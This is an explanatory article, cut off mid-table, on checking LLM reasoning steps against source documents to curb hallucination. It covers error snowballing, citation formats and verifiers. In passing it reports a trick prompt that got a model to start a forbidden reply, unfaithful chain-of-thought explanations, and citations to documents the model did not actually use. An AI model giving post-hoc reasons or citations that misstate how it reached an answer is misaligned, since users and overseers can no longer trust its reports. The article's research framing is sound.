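# Checking a model's reasoning against its sources at each step to prevent hallucination

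## What is checked, against what, and why at every step

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a request. People often use them to answer questions from documents, such as contracts, medical papers or a company's files. Even when the request includes the right document, a model sometimes writes a sentence that the document does not support. Researchers call this hallucination. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, defines it as generated content that lacks support under the standard the task sets. When the task supplies documents, they are usually that standard.

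Source checking compares what the model writes with its source documents. A system can check the finished answer once, or check every sentence of the reasoning that leads to it. The main dispute in the field is whether checking every sentence is worth the extra computation.

### How a model writes from documents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats. Ordinary generation never erases a token, so token 500 depends on all 499 before it, including any that are wrong.

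A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the model chose a rhyme word before writing the line that led up to it. The research also found that the model tends to finish what it has begun. When a trick prompt got it to start a forbidden reply, internal features that promote grammar and self-consistency pushed it to finish the sentence, and it refused only in the next one.

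Many current models write a long passage of intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) credits these "thinking" models with many of the performance gains of the time. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, count each sentence of a trace as one step. In their data, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote an average of 32 steps per question. Some providers show users the whole trace, some show a summary and some show nothing, so an outside checker cannot always test every step.

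Documents, like the question, reach the model through the prompt. Either the user pastes them in, or a search program finds passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages become tokens that precede the answer and make continuations that agree with them more probable. They do not rule out other continuations, so the model can still fill a gap with something plausible from its training. Cleaner training data would not fix this on its own. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that training objectives would lead to errors even if the data contained none.

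### A trial in four steps

Suppose someone asks what happened to the participants in a clinical trial, and the prompt holds two passages. Passage A: the trial enrolled 204 men and 27 women. Passage B: eleven participants withdrew before week 8. The model writes:

1. The trial enrolled 231 people.
2. Eleven withdrew before week 8.
3. So 220 remained.
4. Most of those who left did so because of side effects.

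Only step 4 lacks support, though it reads as smoothly as the rest and side effects are a believable reason for leaving a trial. A step is supported (the technical word is "entailed") if a careful reader who accepts the passages has to accept the step too. The numbers 231 and 220 appear in neither passage, but they are supported because 204 + 27 = 231 and 231 − 11 = 220. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) also excludes from hallucination any paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. A checker that only searched the passages for "220" would reject a good step. A checker that looked only at passage B might do the same, because step 3 needs both passages.

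A claim is a single checkable statement, and a step can contain more than one. "Eleven withdrew, mostly because of side effects" is one step with two claims, and only one of them has support. Even when the steps are marked out, people do not fully agree on where a trace first goes wrong. Two annotators working for Yu and colleagues put the first error in the same place in 41 of 48 traces.

### Supported, true, and actually used

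People often confuse three properties of a model's reasoning. Source faithfulness means that the supplied documents support a statement, and factuality means that the statement is true. Process faithfulness means that the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives the example of a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games were held according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the source. A working source checker accepts "Mars", which is faithful but false. Likewise, if passage A in the trial example contains a typing error and 214 men really enrolled, the passage still fully supports step 1, so checking against it cannot reveal the mistake.

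Process faithfulness, meaning that an explanation describes how the model actually produced its answer, is distinct from both. Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly and, when a user asks how, describes the school method of carrying the one. That method is sound, but Anthropic's researchers found that the model had used two parallel paths instead, one estimating the rough size of the sum and one fixing its last digit. Similarly, a citation can support a sentence even though the model took the content from elsewhere. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that for up to 57% of citations the model did not genuinely rely on the cited document, while Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the figure at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

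Step checkers mostly test source faithfulness because the documents are at hand. Testing truth requires some authority outside the system, and testing process faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

"Twelve withdrew" would contradict passage B. Step 4 contradicts nothing, because passage B gives a number but no reasons. The model can correct "twelve" from passage B, but it needs another passage to support step 4. If it finds none, it has to drop the sentence or mark it as unsupported. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), which checks each sentence before the model writes the next, labels the first kind of fault "False" and the second "Not Enough Information". How serious missing support is depends on the task. If every statement must rest on the supplied document, an unsupported statement is a failure. In an open web search, failing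 to find a source leaves the claim undecided.

The distinction goes back to Maynez and colleagues, whose annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four models and by journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these added information that wasn't in the article, and over 90% of the additions were false. Those rates describe the models of 2020, but one of the paper's examples is still a problem for anyone designing a checker. A model correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, although the article never mentioned the year. Maynez and colleagues favoured tolerating true additions like this, but a lawyer or a drug regulator probably would not.

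The two faults are usually called "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, but the definitions have shifted from paper to paper. Maynez and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination as misusing material from the source, which includes more than direct contradiction, while *EVER* uses the term to mean contradiction. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, which a checker given only two passages about a trial cannot test. Error rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without looking up the definitions.

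### The case for checking before the end

If step 2 had read "twenty-one withdrew", a correct subtraction would have produced the wrong answer, 210, and any later sentence about the dropout rate would have carried the same error. The main argument for checking at every step is that a wrong step stays in the text and the model builds on it.

Zhang, Press and colleagues named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models answered "yes" or "no" in the first token more than 95% of the time, often wrongly, and then wrote a justification. For example, GPT-4 said 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745. When the researchers presented such false claims on their own in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. So the models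 often had the knowledge to reject a claim but made it anyway after giving a wrong answer. This suggests that step checking can work even with a verifier no stronger than the writer, since it may catch the error if it reads the claim separately. The researchers chose questions whose wrong answers lead to easily checked claims, so the percentages may not carry over to harder material. Asking for reasoning before the answer cut the errors sharply, but about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong contained a snowballed claim.

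This experiment observed early errors but did not control how many there were, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) still treats this as the current finding.

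It would be premature to conclude from this design that today's reasoning models don't need step checks, because the planted errors were in the answers of earlier turns, and the models' traces did not refer back to those answers. Within one trace, step 3 has to refer back to steps 1 and 2. The traces that Lu and colleagues collected from the DeepSeek-trained model suggest that errors persist there. About 14% of steps introduced something wrong or unsupported, but at 28% of steps the reasoning as a whole had already gone wrong, according to labels that another model assigned and people spot-checked. Yu and colleagues grade the general claim that unchecked errors accumulate as "limited or mixed", because a longer trace also gives the model more chances to correct itself.

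### What small error rates add up to

A simple calculation often accompanies the argument. If each step has support with probability p, and steps succeed or fail independently, a trace of t steps is free of errors with probability pᵗ. For p = 0.98 and t = 32:

0.98³² ≈ 0.52

Almost half of such traces contain at least one unsupported step, even though 98% of the steps are supported. At 99% per step, 72% of traces have no unsupported steps, and raising that share to 95% takes about 99.8% per step. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to calculate how long a trace can get before its chance of having no unsupported steps falls to s. That length is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the probability that a step is supported. For a 50% chance, it is about 34 steps at 98% and 69 steps at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the usable length.

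The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself, none of which holds in practice. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue from earlier studies that only 5 to 10% of tokens account for most of the risk of error. In the trial these would be "231", "eleven" and "side effects", while grammar largely determines the rest. They replace the single error rate with two. If k of the n tokens are risky, with error rate a, and the others have a much lower rate b, the chance of a correct text is roughly (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Their paper is a synthesis, and nobody had yet measured k, a and b together on one benchmark.

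However, uneven risk alone does not make a clean trace more likely. Five steps at 90% and twenty-seven at 99.5% also average 98%, and the chance of a clean trace is still 52%. The improvement in the two-rate model comes from the assumption that risky tokens make up a smaller share of a text as it grows. Clustering unsupported steps in a few traces has a more direct effect. Suppose that one trace in ten has a fifth of its steps unsupported and the other nine have none. The average is again 98%, but 90% of traces are clean.

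If errors were independent, the measured rate of 14% faulty steps would leave fewer than one in a hundred 32-step traces without an error. Lu and colleagues, however, found that 52% of final answers were free of hallucination. Clustering of errors may explain part of the gap. Another part must come from errors that the model corrected or that the final answer didn't rely on.

Snowballing clusters errors in the same traces. For a given average error rate, fewer traces go wrong than the formula predicts, but those that do contain more errors, so catching the first one prevents more of them.

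### The case for one check at the end

The rival view is that a single check of the finished answer may work as well as checking every step. Yu and colleagues work through a trace in which a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. At step 3 it took the remainder of 1024 to be 29 instead of 1, and it ended with 27 instead of 3. Anyone who redoes the calculation from the question can reject 27 without seeing the trace. The trace also shows where the calculation should restart. Yu and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether that information is worth the extra work.

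The trial partly supports them. If the user only wants to know how many people remained, a checker can derive 220 directly from the two passages, and step 4 may never appear outside the trace. Step checks also raise false alarms, which compound as errors do. A verifier that independently and wrongly rejects 2% of supported steps will interrupt 48% of flawless 32-step traces.

Kang and colleagues counter that corrections made after the draft need increasingly complex revisions once errors have piled up. The two views are nearly the same for long reports, where the reader sees every sentence, so each step is part of the answer and needs a check at some point. They still differ on whether that check should come before the model writes the next sentence.

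### Where a check can act

A builder can intervene at five points, and step 4 of the trial shows how they differ.

| Place | What happens to step 4 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | The model must name a passage for each step, and no passage fits this one | The model can cite passage B anyway |
| Verifier during writing | A second model or program compares the step with both passages before step 5 begins | Each check costs time, and false alarms interrupt good text |
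| Activations | A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values, gives the step a hallucination score | It needs access to the model's internals, and a score cannot supply a missing fact |
| Training | Rewards for supported steps make the model less likely to write it | The model also learns the mistakes of whatever assigns the rewards |
| After the draft | A checker splits the finished text into claims and looks for support for each | Later sentences may already depend on the step |

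## Making the model name its source for each step

Step 4 of the trial example doesn't name its source, so a checker has to search both passages before it can reject the step. Evidence tracing narrows the search by requiring each step to include a pointer to, or a quotation from, the passage it is based on. The format's designer must decide how much text a citation covers, whether the model copies the text or only points to it, and whether the citation comes before or after the step. The format also needs a rule for steps like "220 remained", which no passage states.

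### How much text a citation covers

A citation can cover a document, a paragraph, a sentence, a span of words within a sentence, or a rectangle on a scanned page. Small units save the reader time, but they easily lose context. If passage A read "The trial opened in March. It enrolled 204 men and 27 women", a citation of the second sentence alone would not show what "it" was.

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into numbered blocks, varying the block size from 1 to 32 sentences. They had four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, answer 585 questions and cite the blocks by number. The models always saw the whole document, so only the unit of citation changed. In all 16 comparisons the best block size was larger than the smallest, and in 12 of them it was four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. Moving from single sentences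 to each model's best size changed the correctness of the answers by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

The models apparently found the right part of a document but not the exact sentence. When they cited 8 to 15 single sentences for one statement, a judge model found only 30–39% of those sentences relevant. But the scoring favours large blocks, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is. Wang and colleagues respond that scores on a second measure, whether the cited text as a whole supports the statement, usually fall for the largest blocks. This shows that blocks can be too large, but is weaker evidence that single sentences are too small.

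The best size also depends on the task. In one comparison, Llama-3.3-70B cited best with 16-sentence blocks when summarising government reports and with four-sentence blocks when combining facts from separate Wikipedia articles. For reliable citations that are quick to read, a builder could have the model cite a paragraph and then quote the few words that matter.

### A pointer or a quotation

A pointer such as "passage B" takes only a few tokens and contains no quoted text for the model to get wrong. With a pointer alone, though, a program can check only that the passage exists. A quotation takes longer to write, but a program can search for its words in the source.

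*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to get accurate quotations from two small open models. The first only prompts the model to give a document identifier and a verbatim snippet after every claim. In the second, constrained decoding, a program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a snippet. While the model is writing a snippet, the program blocks every token that would depart from the document's wording. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces any inexact snippet with the most similar one in the cited document.

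On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct evidence when the researchers only asked it for quotations. Constrained decoding raised the score to 55.1, and replacement raised it to 61.9. But on biomedical questions, Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 28.8 to about 21 under both methods.

Replacement can also hide an error. The method accepts a substitute when the two snippets share at least 70% of their distinct words. Suppose the model misquotes passage B as "twelve participants withdrew before week 8". The true and false versions share five of seven distinct words, or 71%, so the program would insert the true quotation. The citation would then match the source, but the step might still say "twelve". After any replacement, the system has to compare the step with the new quotation.

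### Evidence before the step or after it

A citation can influence a claim only if the model writes the citation first. *REFACT* (2026), a method for reasoning with short restated facts, uses this order. Its prompt requires the model to quote its evidence verbatim in a tag before every claim that the supplied facts can support. The quote can be as short as a single name or as long as part of a paragraph.

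A stricter arrangement selects the evidence before any writing starts. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) calls this pre-hoc attribution and notes that it can fail during selection. If the system leaves out passage A, no later step can cite the enrolment figures. Models also do not always cite passages evenly. In the biomedical test by Yeginbergen and colleagues, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents.

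Writing a quotation first helps only if the quotation is real. In *Tree-of-Quote Prompting Improves Factuality and Attribution in Multi-Hop and Medical Reasoning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had models split a question into subquestions and produce a quotation for each without running a search. A program scored how closely each quotation overlapped with a reference text, and the model produced another if the score was low. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average overlap score was 0.725, compared with 0.369 for a simpler method that prompted for quotations but never checked them.

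The effect on answers was less clear. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, GPT-4o's exact-match accuracy rose from 54.2% to 68.6% with checked quotations and fell to 31.2% with unchecked ones. However, a judge that compared meaning instead of wording rated the unchecked method above plain answering, 85.0% to 78.4%. The fall in exact matches therefore reflects how the model worded its answers more than whether they were right. On another question set, MuSiQue, checked quotations lowered DeepSeek-Chat's exact-match accuracy from 43.6% to 38.5%.

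Neither order proves that the model used the passage it names. Khan and Bhuyan got models to cite passages whose only link to the claim was four pasted-in words.

### Steps that no passage states

For steps like "220 remained", the format can include a label showing the checker what kind of support to expect. *GenProve* (2026) has the model attach one of three labels to each citation: "Quotation" for copied wording, "Compression" for condensed text and "Inference" for something the source implies but does not state. *CiteEval* (2025), which evaluates finished answers, also has a category for sentences that follow solely from earlier sentences in the same answer. Step 3 belongs in that category, while step 4 would count as the model's own knowledge.

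A model can label step 4 as an inference from passage B even if it isn't one. A derived step therefore needs to name its premises, which can be passages or earlier steps. If the step is a calculation, it should also include the operation so that a program can repeat it.

Some formats allow much less. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) requires every step to reduce to two entities and one relation between them, all of which the passages must explicitly support. This makes the gap in step 4 easy to see, but the format has no obvious place for a number that the model has computed. Even on standard benchmarks, Kwon and colleagues discarded between 3% and 14% of the questions because they could find no chain of valid steps to the answer. They attribute this to gaps in the benchmarks' evidence.

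### The trial in two formats

The table shows the same four steps with pointers after them and with quotations before them.

| Step | Pointer after the step | Quotation before the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trial enrolled 231 people. (A, inference) | A: "204 men and 27 women"; 204 + 27 = 231. The trial enrolled 231 people. |
| 2 | Eleven withdrew before week 8. (B, quotation) | B: "eleven participants withdrew before week 8". Eleven withdrew before week 8. |
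| 3 | So 220 remained. (steps 1 and 2, inference) | Steps 1 and 2: 231 − 11 = 220. So 220 remained. |
| 4 | Most of those who left did so because of side effects. (B, inference) | B: "eleven participants withdrew before week 8". Most of those who left did so because of side effects. |

In the first format, a program can find missing tags and references to passages that do not exist. In the second, a plain string match can also catch an invented quotation, a changed number inside a quotation and a real quotation credited to the wrong passage. A few more lines of code would catch an arithmetic error such as 231 − 11 = 210.

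Step 4 passes in both formats because its quotation is genuine, even though the quotation doesn't give a reason. A string match also misses a quotation cut in a misleading place. If passage B also included the sentence "No withdrawals were due to side effects", the words "withdrawals were due to side effects" would match exactly.

Exact matching raises false alarms too. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collected facts about plants and animals along with 5.4 million quotations. About 90% of the quotations matched their source exactly. Some of the rest failed only because the database stored quotation marks with a backslash, and others because the model had quoted from a field the program did not search. A checker should ignore such formatting differences but be much more careful with an ellipsis, which can remove a "not".

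Current large models are good at copying text verbatim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of four medical guidelines and 222 questions, and asked for a short verbatim quotation after every clinical claim. Eleven of the models supplied a quotation that matched the guideline text for more than 90% of their claims. A judge model then read each claim with its quotations, but nothing else from the guidelines, and decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim. For claims that failed, the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations.

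| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A string match alone would have passed 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims, but the quotations fully supported only slightly more than a third. Nearly all the others had partial support, as when the claim is "Eleven withdrew, mostly because of side effects" and the quotation gives only the number. The last column shows that the guidelines fully supported most of the failed claims, but the model quoted too little of the text. A low score in this test therefore mostly indicates poor quoting rather than hallucination.

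Adding a second model to check the first does not remove all the errors either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which code checks each quotation, and then a second model judges what the quotation establishes without seeing the first model's interpretation. The verdicts that passed these checks were correct 77% to 81% of the time.

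### Three ways to get such output

Early work used prompting to get models to name their sources. In *CoTAR*, Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to work through the passages before answering, either by copying the relevant spans from each passage, writing a sentence on how each passage answered the question, or listing the relevant passages. GPT-4 then wrote an answer citing spans, sentences or passages.

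Preparation helped most when it matched the form of the citation. Copying spans first raised the average citation score for span citations from 77.8 to 81.9, and writing sentences first raised the score for sentence citations from 75.8 to 79.1. With whole-passage citations, all three kinds of preparation lowered the score slightly. Without preparation, 81% of GPT-4's quoted spans appeared in the passage it cited. Copying spans first raised this to 90%, while putting the passages into its own words first lowered it to 70%. If the output must contain exact quotations, the model should copy them before it paraphrases.

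*Towards Transparent RAG* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, in which the model first lists the numbers of the useful passages, then writes an analysis that names the passage behind each claim, and finally gives a short answer. Ren and colleagues trained two small models with rewards for a correct answer, the right list of passages and the right format.

In one example, the question asks for the party of an official who served under the 42nd governor of Kansas. A model trained without a reward for choosing passages gave the governor's party, Democratic, which appeared in the same paragraph. The TRACE model listed two passages, distinguished the official from the governor and answered "Republican".

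Across three sets of questions that need several passages, TRACE raised the exact-match accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 35.7% to 56.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the passage reward already reached 49.5%, so most of the gain did not come from naming sources. The remaining seven points could come from the passage list, but TRACE also changed other parts of the training. When Ren and colleagues removed a bonus for responses that were right in every respect, the score for listing the right passages fell from 86.2 to 13.6 during training while answer accuracy rose slightly, so the model evidently did not need a correct list to answer correctly.

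A more important limitation for step checking is that the reward and the reported citation score cover only the list at the top. Nothing tests whether the passage named beside a claim in the analysis supports that claim.

Scanned documents need a different kind of pointer, because the text may be in a table or chart. In *Look as You Think*, by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), the model gives a page number and a bounding box (the coordinates of two opposite corners of a rectangle) for each step. In one example, it finds the number of patients by locating the section on clinical characteristics, reading the sentence that refers to a table, checking the table, and boxing the rows for 204 men and 27 women, which it adds to get 231. Steps that only calculate or conclude need no box.

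Asking models to box their evidence without training them to do so made their answers less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 67.7% of questions about single Wikipedia pages right when it answered directly, but only 60.4% when it had to box its evidence at each step. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 73.3% to 52.0%. Liu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model, first on worked examples and then with rewards for well-placed boxes. Its accuracy rose to 73.6%, and the share of final boxes in the right place rose from 2.2% to 53.7%. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the correct box is more than half of the area the two cover together, so two boxes of equal size must overlap by more than two-thirds.

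There are no correct boxes to compare with for the intermediate steps, so a separate model measures how closely the boxed image resembles the text of the step. This can catch a box around the wrong table, but a box can resemble a step without supporting it. For example, a box around "eleven participants withdrew" would probably resemble step 4 quite well.

### Citing during writing or afterwards

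In all three methods, the model cites sources as it writes, which is called generation-time citation. Post-hoc citation adds or checks citations once a draft exists. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of the two, with tests of four methods of each kind. Almost all of them ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by 2025 standards.

The comparison depends on two measures. Citation precision is the share of the citations produced that are correct, and citation recall is the share of the correct citations that the method found. In the trial, the correct citations are A for step 1, B for step 2 and both A and B for step 3, four in all. A model that cites only A, for step 1, has a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/4. Saxena and colleagues combine the two in their harmonic mean, which they call citation correctness:

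2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

Precision on its own rewards a model for citing rarely. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), untrained models had higher precision than trained ones, but they cited very few documents. Wang and colleagues define precision and recall differently, using a judge that reads the cited text, so nobody has to list the correct citations in advance.

Saxena and colleagues also report coverage, which they define as the share of correct citations present in the response. That sounds like recall, but one method has 88% recall and 27% coverage on the same data. The figures would fit better if coverage is the share of items that received any citation and recall is measured only on those items.

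The four datasets are ALCE, which has questions with fairly short documents; LongBench-Cite, which has questions with long documents; REASONS, which asks for the paper behind a scientific sentence; and FEVER, which has short factual claims. Each cell below gives citation correctness and then coverage, in percent. The advanced methods are a generation-time prompt that asks the model to reason about the evidence and a post-hoc system that searches for evidence and verifies each citation.

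| Dataset and timing | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Advanced method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, during writing | 13 / 27 | 32 / 34 | 21 / 37 |
| ALCE, afterwards | 88 / 78 | 34 / 62 | 42 / 75 |
| LongBench-Cite, during writing | 10 / 11 | 17 / 58 | 12 / 65 |
| LongBench-Cite, afterwards | 4 / 6 | 9 / 78 | 12 / 78 |
| REASONS, during writing | 2 / 95 | 28 / 80 | 27 / 97 |
| REASONS, afterwards | 3 / 95 | 27 / 81 | 26 / 99 |
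| FEVER, during writing | 27 / 50 | 77 / 70 | 94 / 27 |
| FEVER, afterwards | 21 / 75 | 67 / 75 | 77 / 74 |

Among the advanced methods, post-hoc citation had 75% coverage on ALCE and generation-time citation had 37%. On FEVER, the generation-time method had 94% correctness and 27% coverage. The post-hoc method had 74% coverage, and the paper gives its correctness as 77% in the detailed results and 75% in the discussion. If coverage means the share of claims with any citation, the generation-time method found the right source for about 24 claims in 100 (0.27 × 0.88) and the post-hoc method for about 53 (0.74 × 0.71). However, none of the generation-time citations was wrong, while about one in six of the post-hoc citations was. The generation-time method therefore suits a product where a wrong citation is worse than a missing one.

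The advanced methods differ in more than when they cite, so the plain retrieval column is a fairer test of timing. There, citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets, though by only one point on REASONS. Correctness was lower on LongBench-Cite and FEVER and about the same on the other two.

Retrieval usually made a bigger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised correctness by 50 points when the model cited while writing and by 46 when it cited afterwards, while the two timings ended up 10 points apart. On REASONS, retrieval added about 25 points and timing made a difference of one point. This is probably because a model cannot cite the right source if that source is not among its candidates, whether it chooses before or after writing the sentence. A search also gives a small model a short list to choose from.

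The ALCE results contradict this explanation. Post-hoc citation without retrieval did best, with perfect precision and 88% correctness, and adding retrieval cut correctness to 34%. It is hard to see how an 8-billion-parameter model could score that well without retrieval unless something in the set-up made the task easy, so the ALCE comparison deserves little weight until someone explains the result.

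The set-up may well have affected the other results, because each dataset was made for one kind of citation and Saxena and colleagues adapted it for the other. On ALCE and LongBench-Cite, the post-hoc methods received a draft without citations. On FEVER, the post-hoc methods attached a source to a fixed claim, while the generation-time methods had to write the statement as well as cite it. On REASONS, the generation-time methods rewrote a given sentence and chose from a list of titles. These tasks test how well a method finds a source for a sentence, but not whether having to cite while writing prevents unsupported sentences, which is the main reason to require citations in a reasoning trace.

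Two library specialists also rated 100 responses for each method and dataset. They counted an answer as correct only if the cited sources supported every claim, which was the case for 69% of answers with generation-time citation and 78% with post-hoc citation. Citation hallucination, where a response cites an invented source or one outside the reference set, occurred in 41% and 37% of responses, respectively. The averages mix methods that ran on different datasets, so the four-point difference means little, but rates near 40% are a good reason to have a program check that every cited source exists.

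Newer studies do not settle whether a model should cite sources as it writes or afterward. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested a method that writes the answer first and then looks for evidence. On one dataset, it chose the right documents far more often than the other methods, scoring 93.7 out of 100. On the biomedical questions, it scored 47.4, below the 58.1 that Qwen3-8B reached when asked to cite as it wrote. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which deals with video, a second pass supplied missing citations on one dataset, but on another it cited general introductory frames for specific technical steps.

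Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on the strongest models. The nearest evidence is the second search by Zhang and colleagues, which raised the share of fully supported claims from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5. The search covered only claims that had already failed, so it could not lower the score. Still, gains of that size suggest combining the two timings, with the model citing as it writes and the system then searching for better evidence wherever a citation falls short. In a reasoning trace, that second search should come right after each step, before the model builds on it.

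## Deciding whether a passage supports a step

A genuine quotation beside a step shows only that the source contains those words. A verifier, which can be a model or a program, still has to judge whether they support the step. It usually splits the step into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, finds passages that may be relevant, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not decidable. A mistake at any stage can produce a wrong verdict.

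### Turning a step into claims

A verifier that checks "Eleven withdrew, mostly because of side effects" as a single claim may accept it because passage B supports the number. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the model tended to accept multipart claims on partial evidence when they were left whole. If the step is split into its two claims, it passes only if both claims pass.

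Each piece also has to make sense on its own. "220 remained" leaves out what remained and when. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, in which a language model fills such gaps from the surrounding text. It puts the added words in brackets because inferred words are less reliable. Step 3 might become "220 participants remained in the trial at week 8". If the model wrote "at the end of the trial" instead, the verifier would reject a good step, since passage B covers only the withdrawals before week 8.

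A claim can also read well but lack the context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson take a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles and extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker that finds Smith opposing AI regulation might reject the claim, even though the original sentence was right. They therefore test whether adding the missing context would change the verdict. When readers would not agree on what a sentence means, their claim extractor, Claimify, extracts nothing from it. A step checker has to flag such sentences, because skipping them would leave vague steps unchecked.

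It is less clear whether this preparation makes verdicts more accurate. When Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) split sentences into two to four facts each in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points, their best small model's fell by 1.4, and the cost rose two- to fourfold. Resolving pronouns and other references changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but improved neither model's accuracy. Tang et al. still expected resolving references to help with finding the right documents.

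Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Splitting helped when each small claim came with evidence that annotators had picked out for it. When the model got the same full set of evidence with every small claim, splitting did not help and often did harm. The favourable result is an upper limit, because the model also received the correct verdict on each small claim.

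Most steps are a single sentence, so a builder could split only those that join several facts. Even if splitting doesn't change accuracy, it shows which part of the sentence to remove.

### From a score to a verdict

With two passages, a verifier can read everything. With thousands, a search program first has to pick candidates, usually by turning each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and comparing the directions of the vectors:

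cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A similarity score is high when two texts are about similar things, so it is useful for finding passage B but not for judging whether the passage supports step 4. Both texts are about people leaving a trial, so a system that accepted every score above a loose cut-off could approve the invented reason in step 4. "Twelve withdrew before week 8" would probably score even higher, although it contradicts the passage. The score also stays the same if the two texts are swapped, but support can hold in only one direction. "Eleven withdrew" supports "some withdrew", but "some withdrew" does not support "eleven withdrew".

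An entailment classifier learns this one-way relation from labelled pairs of passages and claims. It reads both texts together and produces a raw number z for each possible label. A standard formula turns these into probabilities:

p(label) = e^z(label) / (sum of e^z over all labels)

Suppose the raw numbers for passage B and step 4 are 0.2 for "supported", −1.0 for "contradicted" and 2.2 for "neither". The probabilities are then about 12%, 3% and 85%, so the verdict is "not decidable". Keeping that verdict separate is worthwhile because Akhter and colleagues found that abstaining on a small claim damaged the overall verdict much less than a confident mistake did.

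Many classifiers merge "contradicted" and "neither" and return one score between 0 and 1. *MiniCheck* accepts a claim if its score is above 0.5. A higher threshold lets fewer unsupported claims through but also rejects more supported ones. Tang and colleagues note that most checkers return scores near the extremes, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, LLM-AggreFact's ranking of verifiers, still recommends trying a separate threshold for each kind of data, though the largest models gain little from it.

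### Running the trial through a verifier

*MiniCheck* assumes that a single document is enough to support each claim. It scores the claim c against every document D separately and keeps the highest score:

score(c) = max M(D, c)

The scores below are invented to show what this does to the four steps.

| Step | Passage A alone | Passage B alone | A and B together | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
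| 1. 231 enrolled | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.92 | Supported, by an addition within A |
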